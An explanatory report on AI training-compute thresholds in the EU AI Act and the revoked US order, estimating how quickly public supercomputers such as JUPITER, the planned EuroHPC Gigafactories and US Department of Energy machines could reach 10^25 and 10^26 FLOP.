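# Public AI supercomputers and training-compute thresholds

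## What is a training-compute threshold, and why does public computing raise a question about it?

A training-compute threshold is a legal line that sorts AI models by how many calculations it took to train them. Developers of models above the line have extra duties, such as testing the models for dangerous abilities and notifying a regulator. The European Union's AI Act, the bloc's general law on artificial intelligence, sets a line at 10^25 calculations. A US presidential order of October 2023 set one at 10^26, but the next administration revoked the order.

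So far, companies have trained nearly all models of this size. Meanwhile, governments have begun to buy or help finance large computing clusters for AI. In Europe, the main buyer is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), an EU body that acquires public supercomputers and allocates time on them. In the United States, it is the Department of Energy, through its national laboratories. Someone could in principle use one of these machines to train a model that crosses a threshold, and it is much less obvious who would owe the resulting duties in that case.

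### Counting the calculation behind a model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them. During a training run, a computer feeds the model data, usually text split into small pieces called tokens, measures the error in its predictions, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this for weeks or months. The main run, called pre-training, gives the model its general abilities, and shorter rounds of fine-tuning then adapt it to particular uses.

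A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step of arithmetic on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it, while a machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s and so can carry out 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A faster chip would reach the same total sooner. The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP apply to the total used in training, not to the machine's speed.

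The A100 and its successor, the H100, are accelerators, chips that do many of these operations in parallel. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). The manufacturer states a peak speed, but no training run sustains it, because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a run achieves. Computing centres measure usage in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip reserved for one hour.

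Anyone can work out a total from those quantities, and the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives several worked examples. One is a language model with a billion parameters whose developer reported 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, its training used about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, a single H100 performs roughly 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 5.6 million GPU-hours.

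Clusters contain different chips, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same capacity. An A100 counts as about a third of an H100. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the chips sold worldwide had passed that total.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Regulators would like to identify the models that can do serious harm, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and testing it afterwards is slow and open to dispute. Developers can estimate training compute early because they have to plan before reserving thousands of chips for months. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the total before pre-training starts, and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. Compute is also typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the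 number of training examples, so one threshold can stand in for separate limits on model size and the amount of data.

Heim and Koessler add practical reasons. With a given training method, a developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold gets a weaker model, which discourages evasion. An outside party such as a cloud company can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or code. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also spares small developers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds the concentrated supply chain for chips, but notes that companies do not always disclose, or even track, the exact compute used for a model.

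Training compute is only loosely connected to danger. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to make the model more capable, and greater capability tends to increase risk. Heim and Koessler accept that each link is imperfect, which makes compute "a very crude proxy for risk". The harm a capable model does also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society copes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly concludes that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is acceptable.

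The regulator agrees, up to a point. The Commission writes in its guidelines that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and keeps it as the most suitable approach at present. The EU's legislators were just as guarded: in *Recital 111*, on the AI Act Service Desk's site, they described compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for what a model can do. (A recital is a paragraph of the preamble in which legislators give their reasons.)

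Heim and Koessler argue that a compute threshold should serve only as a first filter. The authorities would use it to identify the few models that deserve a closer look, then decide what the developer must do based on better evidence. The AI Act mostly follows this pattern. Crossing 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that the developer may contest, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds.

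A harder criticism is that training-compute thresholds leave out inference, the computation that a finished model performs each time someone uses it. A model can do better on hard problems if it reasons for longer or tries many answers. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither the AI Act nor the revoked American order attached any duty to inference. The paper suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 in one that tries many answers and reasons at length. Those figures are illustrative, not measured, but it is hard to dispute that more inference can make up for less training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a combined measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. This would track ability better, but it would lose much of what made compute attractive as a measure,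 because the amount of inference depends on how people use the model later, and no developer can state that before training.

Developers have other ways to get a more capable model from less counted training compute, such as building on somebody else's model. The Commission's counting rules cover only part of this. The Commission expects a developer who starts from existing weights (the trained parameters of an earlier model) to count the compute used to produce them. But in distillation, where a new model learns from the outputs of a larger one, the compute that trained the larger model is not counted. A modest public project could therefore produce quite a capable model with a low official compute total.

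Definitions also differ in which computation they count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. In the models they knew of, fine-tuning usually added about 1% more computation and, excluding one small robotics model, at most about 14%. They also thought it impractical to measure again after every adjustment. The AI Act instead counts cumulative training compute, which generally means all computation that contributed to the model's abilities before deployment. This includes computation used to generate private synthetic training data, even data the developer later discarded.

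### The lines at 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

The lowest threshold is an indicative test for interpreting the term "general-purpose", which means able to do a wide range of tasks. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech or plays chess does not qualify, however much compute its training took. The duties for ordinary general-purpose models are fairly light, mainly documentation and a copyright policy.

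The Act itself sets the systemic-risk threshold at 10^25 FLOP. Above it, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and the safety duties begin. The Commission can change the threshold, and the legislators expected it to do so as technology changed. The figure is still 10^25 in the text consolidated at 27 July 2026, which appears on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page.

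The third threshold, 10^26 FLOP, comes from the 2023 US executive order on AI. The order has been revoked, but the number is still in use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes it as a standard that has emerged for extra scrutiny.

Published estimates for two models show how large these numbers are. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks the computing behind AI. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data that put the run at around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At full speed those chips would have delivered about 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so if both figures are right, the run used only about a third of their capacity. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used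 246 million H100 GPU-hours and cost $490 million, but warns that the estimate rests largely on xAI's vague public statements.

| Training compute | What it marks | H100 GPU-hours at 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | Commission's indicative test for a general-purpose model | about 56,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | Systemic-risk line in the AI Act | about 5.6 million |
| 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4 (Epoch AI's estimate) | about 12 million |
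| 10^26 FLOP | Line in the revoked US order | about 56 million |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Grok 4 (Epoch AI's estimate) | about 280 million |

In its September 2026 summary, Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. It also estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, a leading model of mid-2026 would have taken around 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Either the leading companies have slowed the growth of their largest runs, or they have stopped publishing enough for outsiders to tell. The older estimates are also uncertain, since those that Epoch AI has to infer from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

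10^25 FLOP no longer marks the frontier. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted 33 models above it and could not rule out another 22. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of the time could do those runs in a month. A public project that reached 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP today would fall under the presumption for the most advanced models, even though it used about one fortieth of Grok 4's compute.

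### Why public machines are an awkward case

The case for compute thresholds assumes that only well-funded developers can reach them. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a final training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, assuming an optimistic rental price, and argue that well-chosen thresholds therefore avoid burdening start-ups and academic researchers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* likewise predicts that only a few companies will be capable of frontier runs, once or twice a year each. This reasoning is weaker for public supercomputers, because a university group can apply for an allocation, which is a grant of machine time, and may pay little or nothing for it. The group could then have as much compute as a well-funded company without the company's lawyers, security staff or safety testers.

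The Commission seems to have had commercial developers in mind. When it set its lowest threshold at 10^23 FLOP, it left several smaller models out of its reference examples because academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research, and it judged such models "unrepresentative" of those the Act should cover. Yet the Act has no general exemption for public bodies. Its definition of a provider, the party responsible for a model, expressly includes a "public authority, agency or other body". A provider's duties apply when it places the model on the EU market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. It is not obvious how that applies to a university that posts a model online for anyone to download.

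Public computing also involves more parties. A company that trains a model in its own data centre owns the machine, decides what runs on it, keeps the usage records and releases the result. On a EuroHPC machine, a consortium of universities and firms may do the training, while a separate hosting entity operates the computer and the EU and several national governments pay for it. The planned AI Gigafactories, larger European sites with mostly private finance, add investors and commercial customers. In the United States, the Department of Energy owns most of its national laboratories and contractors run them, so a model from such a laboratory could be the government's own. In Europe, the Commission enforces these rules and also represents the EU in EuroHPC JU.

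The systemic-risk threshold in the AI Act applies to the total compute used to train one model, so the size of a public machine does not determine whether a model trained on it crosses the threshold. Five hundred projects that each use 2 × 10^23 FLOP on the same supercomputer add up to 10^26 FLOP, but each of their models stays far below 10^25. The American order of 2023 had a second threshold, in FLOP/s, for computing clusters, which required reporting from anyone who possessed a fast enough machine.

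## Which public clusters are large enough to matter?

At 50% utilisation, a cluster of roughly 2,600 H100-equivalents could reach 10^25 FLOP in three months if it did nothing else. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take about 26,000. Many public clusters exceed the smaller size, but few of those running today exceed the larger one, and Europe's largest falls just short of it.

Governments own some public clusters outright, share others with the chipmaker that helped pay for them, and will mainly buy computing time on the planned European Gigafactories. A cluster may be years from running even if it already has a name and a chip count.

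### JUPITER and the AI Factories

JUPITER, which opened in September 2025 at the Jülich research centre in western Germany, is the largest European system in operation. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) for the Gigafactories put its capacity at around 24,000 H100-equivalents. EuroHPC JU owns the machine and covered half of its roughly €500 million budget, while the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia split the rest.

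JUPITER is also part of the AI Factory programme. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) counts 19 AI Factories and 13 associated support centres called Antennas. These counts are a poor guide to computing power, because much of the programme is free help for start-ups and small firms. EuroHPC JU treats JUPITER as the most powerful AI Factory, so none of the others should exceed about 24,000 H100-equivalents.

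It is safer to count France's Alice Recoque as incomplete, although EuroHPC JU lists it in the same release among the supercomputers it has already deployed. The release describes Alice Recoque and JUPITER as Europe's first exascale systems, which means they can run at 10^18 FLOP/s or more in 64-bit arithmetic. A finished exascale machine in France would probably rank close to JUPITER in the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. According to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*, the top five in the November 2026 edition were China's LineShine, three American machines and JUPITER, and the top ten had not changed since June.

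Germany is also preparing a national system, Blue Lion, at the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich. NVIDIA (2026) expects it to come online in 2027 with the company's Vera Rubin chips and about 30 times the computing power of the centre's current machine.

### The design of the Gigafactory call

On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC JU invited consortia of companies, public bodies and investors to bid for up to seven AI Gigafactories, in two lots. Lot 1 is for up to four medium-sized projects, each with at least 25,000 H100-equivalents in phase 1 and 75,000 in phase 2. Lot 2 is for up to three large projects, each with at least 40,000 in phase 1 and 100,000 in phase 2.

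EuroHPC JU set the full sizes at three to four times JUPITER's capacity. A Lot 1 project in phase 1 could therefore be barely larger than JUPITER. If all seven consortia built only the minimum, they would have a total of 220,000 H100-equivalents after phase 1 and 600,000 after phase 2. The phase 2 total is about 4% of the 15 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold worldwide by January 2026.

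The minimums refer to computing capacity, so the number of chips could be much lower. ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026) wrongly describes the sites as having up to 100,000 advanced chips. EuroHPC JU sets no upper limit, and it wants bidders to install the latest accelerators, each equivalent to several H100s. An Nvidia Blackwell chip has about 2.5 times the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so roughly 40,000 would meet Lot 2's final requirement.

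The technical rules may have become stricter since the launch. Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 19 November that Brussels was now demanding more powerful chips. EuroHPC JU had already asked for state-of-the-art hardware in July, so it is unclear how much stricter the new demand is.

A Gigafactory can also be split across several sites, in one or more countries. A large training run needs very fast connections between its chips, which are harder to provide over long distances. For both lots, EuroHPC JU requires at least one site with 75,000 H100-equivalents by phase 2. A Lot 2 project could reach its 100,000 by adding a site of 25,000 elsewhere, so 75,000 is the safer estimate of what a single run could use.

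Most of the money is supposed to come from companies. EuroHPC JU estimates that each Gigafactory will need at least €4–5 billion, and the consortium must pay to build and operate it. The EU and national governments promise to buy computing time and pay for it over five years from the start of phase 1. Buying time gives them no stake in the machine, although some governments also plan to join the consortia.

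In phase 1 the EU would pay up to €100 million per Lot 1 project and €200 million per Lot 2 project. Phase 2 could add €400 million for Lot 1 and €800 million for Lot 2. National governments must at least match these sums. The EU's contribution also cannot exceed 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment, so a Lot 2 consortium would have to spend almost €1.2 billion on equipment in phase 1 to collect the full €200 million.

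The EU would contribute €1 billion across all seven projects in phase 1 and up to €4 billion in phase 2. National contributions would double the public total to up to €10 billion, and the Commission hopes private investors will add another €20 billion. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, noted that only about €1 billion of this €30 billion was committed. Including the matching national funds for phase 1 would bring that to about €2 billion. Phase 2 depends on the next EU budget, which starts in 2028 and has yet to be agreed.

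A consortium has up to 18 months after signing its contract to start running its phase 1 machine. Once new EU money arrives and phase 2 formally begins, it has up to 12 months to install the rest. If a consortium signed in mid-2027, its phase 1 machine would be running by the end of 2028, but the full-scale Gigafactory probably wouldn't be ready before 2029. A consortium could build faster at its own expense, but it would also need enough electricity. EuroHPC JU expects a Lot 2 project to need 20–50 megawatts for computing in phase 1 and at least 150 megawatts in phase 2.

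### Moving deadlines and undecided bidders

EuroHPC JU originally set a deadline of 12 November 2026 for bids. In October it extended the deadline to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because three weeks remained before the original deadline and companies rarely submit bids of this size early.

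The two lots then got different deadlines. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU updated its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), extending the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027 so that all member states could finish their budget procedures and commit funds. For technical reasons, it also discarded every draft and submitted bid in the system and told bidders to enter them again. On 25 November, it moved the Lot 2 deadline to 30 December, as ECO reported. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* attributes the Lot 2 extension to bidders needing more time. The Commission still plans to choose the winners in early 2027 and have construction start that year.

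No submitted Lot 2 bid had come to light by the end of November, but several groups had declared their plans:

- Spain's consortium includes the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the construction group ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing.
- Italy's would have the telecoms company TIM in the lead and the postal group Poste Italiane as coordinator, alongside Eni and Leonardo, as described in Key4biz's *Gigafactory AI, più che le città si candidano le partecipate di Stato*.
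- Portugal is preparing a bid through its development bank and has discussed a joint one with Spain. Its government has promised the project a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes if it wins.

Other telecoms companies have shown interest, though not all have named a lot. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes a Nordic and Baltic consortium that would spread its machines across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. Orange and Iliad belong to another group, AION. Deutsche Telekom was considering a bid but had doubts about the economics.

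Those doubts seem to be common. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays an account in which three unnamed participants in the process said that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. The report is second-hand, but Deutsche Telekom's hesitation is consistent with it. If the participants are right, a Gigafactory could be large enough for a frontier training run and still spend most of its time running finished models.

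### From FASST to the Genesis Mission

A similar ambition began in the United States in July 2024, when the Department of Energy proposed FASST (Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology). The department's national laboratories would prepare their scientific data for AI, build very large computers, train models on them and apply the models to research, energy and national security. Congress never enacted the plan. A Senate bill from Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski, the Department of Energy AI Act, would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, but it lapsed when the congressional term ended in January 2025.

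Much of the idea returned in November 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in scientific research. Its first year includes 297 projects, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. An executive order cannot appropriate money, but the department had already turned to chipmakers for part of the investment and had announced its main partnerships with them in October 2025. The Genesis Mission therefore took over machines that were already planned.

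### American machines in operation

Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, opened to scientific users in November 2026. It has more than 4,000 AMD GPUs and a peak speed of 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, about 10,000 times that of an H100. AMD supplied nearly all of its components and some of the funding. In return, AMD can use about half of the machine's time, as The Vanguard USA reported, and the rest goes to the Genesis Mission.

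The TOP500 understates Lux's capacity for AI training because it ranks machines by a benchmark in 64-bit arithmetic. Many scientific simulations need that precision, but AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Lux ranks 14th, with about a sixth of the score of Frontier, an older machine at the same laboratory. In 16-bit arithmetic, Lux has about 70% of Frontier's peak speed, with roughly a ninth as many GPUs.

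By the same measure, the department's older supercomputers are surprisingly large. Frontier comes to about 15,000 H100-equivalents. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has about 44,000 AMD chips, each with roughly the same peak 16-bit performance as an H100. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, has more than 60,000 Intel GPUs, equivalent on paper to perhaps 50,000 H100s. The US government therefore already has two clusters above the 26,000 mark. However, engineers designed both mainly for scientific simulation, and El Capitan mainly supports the nuclear weapons programme. Dedicating either machine to one language model for three months would be an unusual decision.

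### Equinox, Solstice and later American systems

Argonne is also due to receive two Nvidia machines, which the Department of Energy announced in October 2025 in partnership with Nvidia and Oracle. Equinox would have 10,000 Blackwell GPUs, or about 25,000 H100-equivalents, and Solstice would have 100,000, or about 250,000 H100-equivalents.

Equinox was due in the first half of 2026 but does not seem to have opened by November. TechRadar called Lux the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live, and Oak Ridge called it the first major addition to the department's computing infrastructure for the mission. Laboratories often claim firsts, but these descriptions would be strange if Equinox, which is more than twice as large, were already running at Argonne.

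Solstice is more uncertain. The original plan was clearly for Blackwell chips, since the partners advertised a combined 2,200 exaflops for the two machines, or 20 petaflops per GPU, which matches Nvidia's rating for Blackwell in 4-bit arithmetic. Reports in May 2026 said that Solstice would use Vera Rubin chips instead. When Nvidia listed upcoming Vera Rubin supercomputers in June, it named the Leibniz centre, Los Alamos National Laboratory and a computing centre at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, but not Argonne. That counts slightly against a switch, although a press release need not list every customer. The choice would make a large difference, because 100,000 Rubin GPUs, at about four H100-equivalents each, would equal about 400,000 H100s.

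The partners presented Solstice as a public-private project in which industry would invest in the machine and use it. It is unclear who would own it and how much time the department would get. If the partners followed the same arrangement as for Lux, the department would get about half of the machine's time, still more than any planned Gigafactory's minimum.

Several other systems are further along, though their sizes are harder to compare. Discovery, the successor to Frontier at Oak Ridge, is due for delivery in 2028 and is part of the same partnership with AMD as Lux. Lawrence Berkeley's next machine, Doudna, will use Vera Rubin chips in a Dell system. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, is preparing two more, Mission and Vision, at Los Alamos. NNSA (2026) confirmed that Hewlett Packard Enterprise would build both on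 the Vera Rubin platform. Mission should be fully deployed in 2027 and Vision in 2028, according to Bennet (2026), in *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*.

### Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea

Switzerland's Alps, which opened in 2024, has about 10,750 Nvidia GH200 chips. Each combines a CPU with a GPU of the H100's generation, so Alps is about the size of Lux. Britain's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has about 5,450 of the same chips. Japan's ABCI 3.0 has about 6,100 H200s, which have more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed. All three pass the lower mark but fall well short of the higher one.

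South Korea's national supercomputing institute, KISTI, ordered a system with about 8,500 GH200s in 2025. That October, the government announced a plan with Nvidia for up to 50,000 newer GPUs in state-backed data centres. That would exceed the capacity required of a full Lot 2 Gigafactory, but the chips would be split among several operators.

### The inventory at the end of November 2026

The sizes below are approximate and rest on peak speeds. For the Gigafactories they are minimums per project.

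| System | Owner or operator | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | US Department of Energy, Argonne | 50,000 on paper | Running |
| El Capitan | US Department of Energy, Lawrence Livermore | 44,000 | Running |
| JUPITER | EuroHPC JU, Jülich | 24,000 | Running |
| Frontier | US Department of Energy, Oak Ridge | 15,000 | Running |
| Alps | Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | 10,750 | Running |
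| Lux | Oak Ridge, with investment from AMD | 10,000 | Running |
| ABCI 3.0 | Japan's national research institute AIST | 6,100 | Running |
| Isambard-AI | University of Bristol, with UK government funding | 5,450 | Running |
| Equinox | Argonne, with Nvidia and Oracle | 25,000 | Announced for early 2026; apparently late |
| KISTI's sixth supercomputer | South Korean government institute | 8,500 | Ordered in 2025 |
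| Alice Recoque | EuroHPC JU, France | Unclear | Probably incomplete |
| Blue Lion | Leibniz Supercomputing Centre, Germany | Unclear | Due in 2027 |
| Doudna | US Department of Energy, Lawrence Berkeley | Unclear | In preparation |
| Mission and Vision | US Department of Energy, Los Alamos | Unclear | Due in 2027 and 2028 |
| Discovery | US Department of Energy, Oak Ridge | Unclear | Delivery due in 2028 |
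| Solstice | Argonne, with Nvidia and Oracle; ownership unclear | 250,000 (Blackwell) or 400,000 (Vera Rubin) | Announced; date uncertain |
| Up to four Lot 1 Gigafactories | Private or mixed consortia | 25,000, then 75,000 | Bids due 4 February 2027 |
| Up to three Lot 2 Gigafactories | Private or mixed consortia | 40,000, then 100,000 | Bids due 30 December 2026 |

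## How long would these machines need to reach 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP?

A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the full size of a large Gigafactory, would need about three days to reach 10^25 FLOP and about a month to reach 10^26. JUPITER would need 12 days to reach 10^25 and four months to reach 10^26. These estimates are for the whole machine training one model without a break, in 16-bit arithmetic and at 40% utilisation. Failures and shared use would make the runs longer, while 8-bit arithmetic could cut the times almost in half.

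### The hardware formula

The European Commission describes two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips and L is the length of the run in seconds. H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is the utilisation as a fraction. If a cluster contains chips of different speeds, H is their average speed, weighted by the number of each type. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results.

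Rearranging the formula gives the length of a run: L = C ÷ (N × H × U). For 100,000 H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The combined peak speed is 100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 = 9.89 × 10^19 FLOP/s.
2. At 40% utilisation, the cluster actually performs 3.96 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP a day.
3. Dividing 10^25 by 3.96 × 10^19 gives roughly 253,000 seconds, which is 2.9 days.
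4. Reaching 10^26 takes ten times as long, about 29 days.

The 50% utilisation in the Commission's examples would shorten the first run to 2.3 days. The leaked figures for GPT-4 imply utilisation of about a third, so 40% is a reasonable middle value.

### Days to each threshold

The same method works for Equinox and Solstice, whose Blackwell GPUs each have a dense 16-bit peak of about 2.5 quadrillion FLOP/s. "Dense" means the chip carries out every multiplication. Manufacturers often quote a figure twice as high for sparse arithmetic, in which the chip skips half the multiplications because one of the numbers in each is zero.

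When Nvidia announced the two machines, it did not specify which version of Blackwell they would use, as HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* pointed out. The versions have about the same 16-bit speed, so the choice hardly affects the time needed. Solstice's financing looks unsettled. In July 2026, Argonne was still looking for private partners for a centre with 100,000 GPUs, according to Smith (2026), in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*. The centre is probably Solstice under a new name, since it would also have 100,000 Nvidia GPUs. Its first phase alone would need at least $6 billion.

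The table uses 40% utilisation throughout and treats each H100-equivalent as 989 trillion FLOP/s.

| System | H100-equivalents | Days to 10^25 FLOP | Days to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solstice, if it uses Vera Rubin | 400,000 | 0.7 | 7.3 |
| Solstice, if it uses Blackwell | 250,000 | 1.2 | 12 |
| Lot 2 Gigafactory, phase 2 minimum | 100,000 | 2.9 | 29 |
| Lot 1 Gigafactory, phase 2 minimum | 75,000 | 3.9 | 39 |
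| Aurora | 50,000 on paper | 5.9 | 59 |
| El Capitan | 44,000 | 6.6 | 66 |
| Lot 2 Gigafactory, phase 1 minimum | 40,000 | 7.3 | 73 |
| Equinox | 25,000 | 12 | 117 |
| Lot 1 Gigafactory, phase 1 minimum | 25,000 | 12 | 117 |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 12 | 122 |
| Frontier | 15,000 | 20 | 195 |
| Alps | 10,750 | 27 | 272 |
| Lux | 10,000 | 29 | 293 |
| ABCI 3.0 | 6,100 | 48 | 480 |
| Isambard-AI | 5,450 | 54 | 537 |

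Every running machine in the table could reach 10^25 FLOP in under two months. Only Aurora and El Capitan could reach 10^26 FLOP within three months, and 40% utilization may be optimistic for both because they were designed for scientific simulation.

The Gigafactory times are probably too short, because EuroHPC JU defines an H100-equivalent differently. Its score for each chip combines memory speed with computing speed at several precisions, weighted 35% for 16-bit arithmetic, 37.5% for 8-bit, 22.5% for 4-bit and 5% for 32-bit. The H100 has no built-in support for 4-bit arithmetic and scores zero on that part, which inflates the scores of newer chips relative to it. A GB300, the later version of Blackwell, counts as 4.55 H100s in a full rack, although its 16-bit peak is only about 2.5 times the H100's.

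About 22,000 of these chips would therefore meet the requirement for 100,000 H100-equivalents, whereas matching 100,000 H100s in 16-bit speed would take 40,000. In 16-bit training, the 22,000 chips would match only about 55,000 H100s, so they would take 5.3 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and 53 days to reach 10^26. A Lot 1 consortium that met its phase 1 minimum with the same chips would need seven months instead of four to reach 10^26. The figure for JUPITER is more reliable because its chips are from the same generation as the H100.

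### Why advertised exaflops mislead

One exaflop is 10^18 FLOP/s, but announcements often omit the numerical precision. NVIDIA (2025) advertised 2,200 exaflops for Equinox and Solstice based on Blackwell's 4-bit rating of 20 quadrillion FLOP/s per chip, which is eight times the chip's dense 16-bit peak.

The factor of eight comes from three doublings. A chip can process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and 4-bit numbers about twice as fast as 8-bit ones. Counting sparse arithmetic doubles the figure a third time.

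The two machines would need just over a day to reach 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit training. Putting 2,200 exaflops into the formula at 40% utilisation gives about three hours, which understates the time for 16-bit training.

Traditional supercomputer figures cause the opposite error, because computing centres usually quote 64-bit speeds. At JUPITER's 64-bit speed of one exaflop, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take 289 days, but in 16-bit arithmetic the machine needs about 12. Advertised speeds also distort comparisons between machines. Equinox and Solstice look some 800 times as fast as El Capitan, which has a 64-bit peak of about 2.7 exaflops, but in 16-bit arithmetic they would be about six times as fast.

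According to TechRadar, Oak Ridge lists Lux's peak as 0.317 exaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, 20 in 8-bit and 40 in 4-bit. The 4-bit figure is 126 times the 64-bit one. For 16-bit training, the relevant peak is about 10 exaflops.

### The effect of 8-bit training

The Commission expects developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision, and a chip can do about twice as many 8-bit multiplications as 16-bit ones in the same time. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s training entirely in 8-bit arithmetic would reach 10^25 FLOP in about a day and a half and 10^26 in about 15 days.

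The real saving would be somewhat smaller. Developers usually keep the most sensitive calculations in higher precision, and utilisation tends to fall when the arithmetic speeds up because the connections between chips do not get any faster.

Training a model of a given size on a fixed amount of data takes about the same number of operations at any precision, so lower precision shortens the run without bringing the model closer to a threshold. Precision matters more to a developer with a fixed allocation of GPU-hours. At 40% utilisation, 3.5 million H100 GPU-hours yield about 5 × 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, half the systemic-risk threshold. In 8-bit arithmetic they could yield nearly 10^25, and the developer might well use the extra operations to train a larger model.

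Developers also need to match the peak speed in the formula to the precision of the training run. If they entered the H100's 16-bit peak for an 8-bit run and left the utilisation at 40%, they would report half the true total. The Commission allows an error of 30% of the reported estimate.

If developers moved whole training runs to 4-bit arithmetic, machines that handle it well could reach the thresholds in as little as a quarter of the 16-bit time. However, Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) associates Lux's 4-bit peak with inference and its 8-bit peak with training.

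### How much utilisation matters

Time is inversely proportional to utilisation, so a run at 20% takes twice as long as one at 40%. The differences are largest in absolute terms for 10^26 FLOP:

| System | Days to 10^26 at 20% | At 30% | At 40% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 244 | 163 | 122 | 98 |
| 40,000 H100-equivalents | 146 | 98 | 73 | 59 |
| 75,000 H100-equivalents | 78 | 52 | 39 | 31 |
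| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 59 | 39 | 29 | 23 |
| Solstice with Blackwell | 23 | 16 | 12 | 9 |

To reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, JUPITER would need to sustain about 54% utilisation, which is ambitious for a run on a whole machine. El Capitan would need 30% and Aurora 26%. JUPITER would reach 10^25 FLOP in less than a month even at 20% utilisation.

Larger runs tend to have lower utilisation because the chips spend more time waiting. Utilisation also depends on software. A team with years of experience on one kind of chip may get a much higher share of the chip's peak performance than a team that has just moved its code to another kind.

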